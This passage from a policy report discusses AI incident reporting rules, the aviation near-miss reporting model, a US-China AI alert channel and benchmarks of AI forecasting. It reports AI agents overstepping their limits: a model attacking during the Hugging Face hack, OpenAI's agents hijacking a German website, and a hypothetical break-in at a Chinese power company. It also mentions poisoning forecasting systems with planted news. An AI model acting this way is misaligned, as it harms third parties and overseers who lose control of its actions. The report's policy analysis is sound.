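The Cyber Resilience Act covers products with digital parts, from operating systems to robot lawnmowers, whether or not they contain AI. A manufacturer with reliable evidence that an attacker has exploited a flaw in its product must send a warning within 24 hours and more details within 72. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. Manufacturers generally don't have to report a newly discovered flaw that nobody has exploited, so the law doesn't replace coordinated disclosure. Most of the Act's other requirements apply from December 2027.

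### What aviation did

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's pilots.

In 1976 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and NASA set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System to share warnings about safety hazards. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send confidential reports of near misses and mistakes to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes names and other identifying details, alerts the FAA and others to urgent hazards, and publishes many of the reports in a searchable database. If someone reports an accidental violation within ten days, the FAA will usually waive the penalty.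 These protections don't cover crimes or accidents.

NASA has received more than two million reports, so people in aviation evidently trust the system enough to use it. It is much harder to establish how many lives the system has saved. Fatal airline accidents in the United States have become far rarer since the 1970s, but pilots also gained better training, radar and aircraft. After the TWA crash, the FAA also required airliners to carry alarms that warn pilots when they are too close to the ground, which directly address that kind of accident. NASA warns that voluntary reports can't show how common a problem is.

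SB 53 works very differently from aviation's reporting system. It mostly requires reports after harm has occurred, while aviation collects near misses. Its reports come from companies, and it protects only some of the employees who might speak up. Whistleblowers can go to the attorney general, who can sue, but the law creates no neutral body to collect reports solely to learn from them. California could keep the duty to report serious incidents and add a confidential channel for near misses, open to anyone who works on AI.

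Copying aviation completely would be difficult. After the TWA crash, investigators could examine the chart, the controller's instructions and the crew's conversation. To explain the Hugging Face hack, they would need to know how strong the test environment was, what the prompts rewarded, and how the models differed from public versions. Even then, nobody may be able to say why a model attacked. Experts also disagree about when a model has "deceived" someone or when a developer has "lost control", so two companies might describe the same event differently. Airlines often fly the same aircraft, but AI developers compete with secret models and may fear that a detailed report would reveal how an unreleased one works.

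### What public databases miss

Without mandatory reports, researchers rely on public collections of incidents. The AI Incident Database, which began in 2020, accepts submissions from anyone and records mainly incidents that appear in the news. The OECD runs a monitor that searches news articles automatically. Stanford University's AI Index counted 233 incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2024, 56% more than in 2023. The increase could mean that AI is doing more harm, more people are using it, or journalists are paying more attention.

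Incident databases that rely on news reports skew toward incidents that are dramatic, easy to understand and visible to outsiders. A false arrest caused by face recognition is likely to make the news, but a benefits system that wrongly rejects a few people each week may go unnoticed. Incidents inside AI companies are especially easy to miss. OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website in May 2026, but the public didn't learn of it until Reuters reported it in September.

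Entries can also lack basic facts. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth et al., 2024) reviewed more than 750 incidents and found that editors often could not determine the cause, the extent of the harm or the technical details of the system. It concluded that some uncertainty is unavoidable and that databases should record it openly. Bengio and colleagues found that individual cases of AI-generated scams and fraud are well documented, but that systematic data on how common or severe they are remains limited. A public database can show that a kind of failure happens, but a low count is not evidence that the failure is rare.

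### Too few reports, too many, or too late

A company has a reason not to report an incident that could bring bad publicity or a lawsuit. Badly written rules can make this worse, because if a duty to report applies only when a risk assessment finds a problem, a company can avoid reporting by assessing less. Arnold and Llerena would set minimum standards for assessments, keep reports confidential and let companies submit some information in anonymous, combined form. They would also give officials the power to investigate, because otherwise the companies that volunteer the most information would attract the most scrutiny.

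Wider rules would also overwhelm officials with reports, as Project Glasswing overwhelmed open-source maintainers. Arnold and Llerena would require brief, periodic reports for most incidents and full, rapid ones only for the worst. A company could send a short notice during an emergency and the details later. These measures would reduce the burden, but someone with technical knowledge would still have to sort the reports, and state agencies have few such people.

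A collection of reports about unfixed flaws is also a tempting target for attackers, and the details could leak early, as they did with PHP2Shell. The risk is smaller under the Cyber Resilience Act because it only requires companies to report vulnerabilities that at least one attacker already knows about, but a leak would still help other attackers. The Act therefore lets national response teams delay passing on a report when sharing it would be dangerous, though a delay leaves other defenders without a warning.

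Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, who works at the security company Alias Robotics, argues in *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) that automated attacks will outpace the Act. The paper cites data on 3,549 vulnerabilities with known exploits, whose median time from disclosure to exploit fell from 771 days in 2018 to zero in 2025. By the time a manufacturer files a 24-hour warning, attackers could have tried the flaw on every exposed machine. As with Mandiant's averages, the most recent figures are probably too low, but attackers did reach PHP servers in far less than a day.

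Mayoral-Vilches also questions the law's trigger for reporting, which assumes that exploitation is rare and that manufacturers can detect it. If AI agents constantly probe every product, manufacturers may see endless signs of attack, or no reliable evidence if the agents leave few traces. *Certifying Ghosts* proposes continuous defence by AI agents as the remedy, and Alias Robotics sells AI security tools.

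These are good arguments against relying on reports to stop the first wave of attacks. In the first few hours, defenders need automatic updates and blocking rules that work without action by an official. Reports can still help the many organisations that take weeks to install a patch, and can prompt them to check whether an intruder is already in their systems. They can also help regulators find suppliers that repeatedly release the same kind of flaw.

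### The channel between Washington and Beijing

An AI incident can also cross a border, as happened with the hijacked German website. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese power company by accident, Chinese officials might mistake it for a deliberate attack by the US government. A quick explanation could prevent retaliation, and technical details could help the victim remove the agents.

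In September 2026 the two governments agreed to set up a channel for such incidents. The White House announced the agreement on 25 September, after President Xi's visit to Washington, and China's State Council confirmed it the next day, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The American statement uses the term "SI incidents", where SI stands for super intelligence, President Trump's preferred name for AI. The Chinese statement uses the term "AI incidents", so the channel is presumably not limited to AI that surpasses humans. The governments also agreed to hold regular talks on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round due by November.

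The US-China alert channel was still in development on 12 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). It was meant to cover serious incidents involving either country's models, and the governments also planned to exchange good practice for testing those models. The September announcements did not define an incident, set a deadline or say who would answer a call.

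A channel for warnings between the United States and China helps only if both governments use it. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two countries need a habit of talking before an emergency. Regular test calls and exchanges about minor incidents would help build that habit. Each government also has to learn about an incident before it can warn the other, but under California's current rules, a company whose models broke into a foreign network might not have to tell anyone.

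## Using AI to forecast events for decision-makers

A government that learns of an AI incident still has to judge what will happen next. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese power company, as in the earlier example, American officials who wrongly expected retaliation might take precautions that looked like preparation for an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues proposed using machine learning to improve such judgements, since leaders who misread a crisis can misuse even a reliable AI system. Forecasts can also give defenders more time. A water company that expects criminals to gain a new hacking ability within six months can start replacing its weakest equipment now.

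Expert opinion alone is a poor basis for these decisions. In the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that highly respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the Cold War was going, and governments had no reliable way to tell whom to believe (Harford, 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). One solution is to ask experts for probabilities and score their forecasts once the outcomes are known. The people who consistently score best in forecasting tournaments, known as superforecasters, are rare, and hiring a team of them can cost thousands of dollars and take weeks. An AI system that forecast as well could answer far more questions.

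### Scoring a forecast

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

Forecasters do best on average by giving their honest estimate. If an event has a 70% chance, a forecast of 70% has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. A forecast of 90% has a worse expected score of 0.25.

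A forecast of *p* for an event whose true chance is *q* adds (*p* − *q*)² to the best possible expected Brier score. This makes the Brier score a weak test of forecasts about rare disasters. If a catastrophic attack has a 2% chance, a forecaster who rules it out adds only 0.0004 to their expected score, but a government should prepare very differently for a 2% chance than for none. A system could therefore do well on a general test and still be unreliable about the events that matter most for safety.

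### How ForecastBench works

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI forecasts with those of superforecasters and the general public. Epoch AI points out that a model cannot have memorised the answers in training, because the questions are about events that have not happened yet. One early question was whether people would widely blame an AI cyberattack for a billion-dollar infrastructure disaster in a G20 country before 2025.

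The benchmark began with 1,000 questions, according to *ForecastBench* (2024). Each round now has 500 questions. Half are "dataset" questions, which software generates from sources such as economic statistics, share prices and records of armed conflict. The other half are "market" questions, which come from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and similar forecasting sites. The organisers update the scores as outcomes become known.

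In the first comparison, where lower scores are better, the public's median forecasts scored 0.145, the best AI system 0.133 and the superforecasters 0.111. The superforecasters were still ahead in an update the following year. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the update by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, opens with a disagreement between two commentators. Nate Silver expected AI to need 10–15 years to match the best human forecasters, while Tyler Cowen expected one or two.

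### The standings in 2026

Cowen's guess looks better so far. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best came from Cassi AI, and others came from xAI and Google DeepMind. The p-value for Cassi's system was 0.41, so a difference as large as the one observed would be unsurprising if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate. The institute considers the results more consistent with AI matching superforecasters than with AI beating them.

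The human forecasts in the comparison date from 2024, and Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that FRI was comparing them with constantly improving machines. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer, but FRI also acknowledges the problem. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) reports that 39 superforecasters made their forecasts on a single day, and that only 57 of their market questions had an outcome by August 2026. The newer AI systems answered different questions, so FRI has to adjust for difficulty, and it says this adjustment grows less reliable over time. FRI planned to collect new superforecaster predictions in autumn 2026.

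It is also unclear what the market half of the test measures, because participants see the market's estimate from ten days before their forecasts are due. Dominus, a pseudonymous analyst, calculated what someone would score by submitting that estimate. The results use ForecastBench's newer index, on which a perfect forecaster scores 100 and one who always answers 50% scores 50.

| Forecaster | Index on market questions (higher is better) |
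|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own test models, without the market's estimate | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the market's estimate | 68.1 |
| Anyone who copies the market's estimate | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters, who also saw the estimate | 75.6 |
| Cassi | 76.6 |

Of the 527 entries that Dominus tested, 442 did significantly worse than the estimate they were given. After allowing for the number of tests, none did demonstrably better, although Cassi and the superforecasters came closest. This matters because decision-makers have many questions that no market covers, such as whether someone will attack a water company's pumps.

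The forecasting site Metaculus separately tests AI in tournaments where a team of ten professional forecasters competes with a team of the ten best AI bots on new questions. In the spring round, Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts so that the bots could not copy them. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals won the summer round by an average of 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.935). On a yes-or-no question, this is like the professionals giving 50% to what actually happened and the bots giving 49.9%. In the second quarter of 2025, the gap was 20 points, which is like 50% against 41%.

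Individual professionals still took the top four places in the summer round. That summer, though, an AI won the site's seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). Robert de Neufville, who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, had argued a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (August 2026), he judged that they had come close.

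### How a forecasting system works

*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail how the investment firm Bridgewater's own forecasting system produces a probability in four stages.

**Gathering evidence.** Several AI agents work on the question separately. Each searches the news, reads the results and decides what to look for next. Each also looks for a base rate, which is how often similar events have happened before. For example, if attackers had caused a major power cut in two of the past ten years, an agent might start with a 20% chance for the coming year and then adjust for recent news.

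One agent may miss an important article or rely on the wrong base rate, so the system averages ten forecasts. The average is more accurate than a typical single forecast because some of the errors cancel out.

A supervising agent looks for points on which the ten forecasts disagree and runs more searches to resolve them. It replaces the average only if it is highly confident in the change. In an earlier design, a model just read all the forecasts and chose a final number, but this did worse than the average because the model gave too much weight to unusual opinions.

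The models were too cautious and gave too many forecasts near 50%, so the system raises the odds of each forecast to the power of √3, or about 1.73. A forecast of 70% has odds of 7 to 3, or 2.33. Raising this to the power of 1.73 gives odds of about 4.3, or a probability of 81%. This change improves the expected Brier score only if events originally forecast at 70% happen more than about 76% of the time. It would make the forecasts of a well-calibrated or overconfident model worse.

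| Forecasts on the original ForecastBench questions | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| One AI forecast | 0.118 |
| Average of ten | 0.114 |
| With the supervising agent | 0.113 |
| With the final correction | 0.108 |
| Superforecasters | 0.111 |

The difference between the full system and the superforecasters is not statistically significant. Bridgewater also ran this test after many of the outcomes were known, so a search could return the answer. Alur and colleagues estimated that this happened in about 1.65% of search results and found that it barely affected the scores.

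They also tested the system on 64 questions that were still open. It scored 0.100 and the prediction market scored 0.111, but 64 questions were too few to show which was better. Without access to news, the system scored 0.361, much worse than always answering 50%. On a larger and harder set of past questions from active markets, the market did better, scoring 0.111 to the AI's 0.126. Combining the two forecasts gave a score of 0.106, better than either alone, so the AI's forecasts contained some information that the market's did not.

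### From accurate forecasts to better decisions

An accurate forecast helps only if someone uses it well. *AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger and Park, 2024) reports an early trial that gave some people an assistant designed to forecast well and others an assistant designed to be overconfident and ignore base rates. The first group was 41% more accurate, and the second 29% more accurate, than people who had a weaker model that gave no numerical predictions. These figures exclude one question with extreme results, which the researchers chose to leave out during exploratory analysis. Surprisingly, even the bad assistant helped, but the trial cannot show whether its users noticed its faults.

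A small pilot found much larger differences between users. In *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, Ming (2026) had people forecast real events with or without AI, then sorted the AI users by how they had used it.

| Who made the forecast | People | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 35 | 0.147 |
| People who mostly adopted the AI's answer | 24 | 0.104 |
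| People who used AI to check a guess they had already made | 9 | 0.317 |
| People who reasoned back and forth with the AI | 9 | 0.038 |
| AI alone, average of four models | – | 0.055 |

The people who reasoned with the AI did best, but they also scored higher on tests of curiosity and intellectual humility, so their method may not be the reason. Two of the groups had only nine people each, which makes the exact scores unreliable. The overall average is more informative because it does not depend on how people were sorted into groups. The 42 people with AI averaged about 0.136, only slightly better than people without it and much worse than the AI alone. Giving officials a good forecasting system may therefore achieve little if they use it badly.

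None of these studies measured whether a forecast led to a better decision in a government or company, so the case for forecasting as a safety measure still depends on the untested assumption that accurate forecasts improve decisions. Alexander, in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, reports that some start-up founders say they have made money by trading on AI forecasts, but these profits are self-reported, and trading is an unusually simple use. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) publishes AI forecasts and their reasoning beside those of experts, which lets officials compare them but does not show that anyone acted on them.

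That step is difficult partly because decision-makers need answers to conditional questions. A minister wants to know what will happen if the government orders hospitals to disconnect old equipment, and what will happen if it does not. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that FRI tested AI on such questions about a year earlier and found that it did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement but thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters.

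Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead decision-makers. Attacks may be more common in years when a government declares a cyber emergency because governments declare emergencies when they expect attacks, not because the declarations cause them. An AI system could make separate forecasts for many combinations of circumstances and compare cases that differ only in the government's choice, but nobody can rerun the real world to check the answer. FRI is therefore testing AI on *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what follows.

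Forecasts of AI progress would be especially useful for giving defenders time, but forecasters have a poor record of predicting it. In summer 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous maths problems, that year. Alexander cites this as an example of forecasters underestimating AI. Even good forecasters would sometimes miss like this, since events with a 5% chance should happen one time in 20, but he reports that top forecasters have made the same mistake every year. An organisation that planned its defences around their forecasts would probably have started too late.

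### What could go wrong

**Over-reliance.** Officials may accept a bad forecast because the system is usually right, much as doctors can miss errors in AI advice. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) tested an alternative in which a person and an AI decide separately, and a second person breaks the tie if they disagree. In every dataset tested, this was more accurate than showing people the AI's advice, because people could not tell good advice from bad well enough. The method suits yes-or-no decisions better than probabilities. To apply it to geopolitical forecasts, *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) had to convert each probability into a yes or no, which would turn a 10% chance of war into a "no". Officials could keep the probabilities and still write down their own estimate before seeing the AI's.

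**Shared errors.** If ten advisers are each typically wrong by 20 percentage points and their errors are independent, their average forecast will typically be off by only about six points. If all ten rely on the same model and repeat its mistake, the average will still be off by 20, and their agreement will make it look more trustworthy. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) cites research in which AI advice made individuals more accurate but the group less accurate. Using several models helps only if they make different mistakes, and their quality still matters. In the Metaculus tournament, a team of all 274 bots did much worse against the professionals than the best ten did. Bridgewater's AI and the prediction market were more accurate together than either was alone, which suggests that this is a better combination.

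**Forecasts can change the outcome.** If an agency announces a 60% chance of an attack on hospitals, the hospitals may improve their defences and prevent it. The forecast would then get a poor Brier score of 0.36, even though it was useful. A forecast can also cause the event it predicts, for example by frightening a bank's customers into withdrawing their money. Agencies can reduce the first problem by recording two forecasts, one assuming that hospitals act on the warning and one assuming that they don't, although only one of them can be scored. For bank failures and military crises, agencies may need to keep their forecasts private.

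Criminals could use the same forecasting systems to predict when a company will be slow to respond or which ransom it will pay. They could also plant false news for the systems to find, which is a serious risk because accuracy depends so heavily on search. Developers can guard against this by favouring trusted sources and requiring independent confirmation of surprising reports. Defenders may also be able to forecast better than attackers because they have private information, such as which of their machines still need patches. Keeping a forecast secret stops criminals from using it, but it also leaves small hospitals and water companies without a warning and prevents outsiders from checking whether the forecaster is trustworthy.
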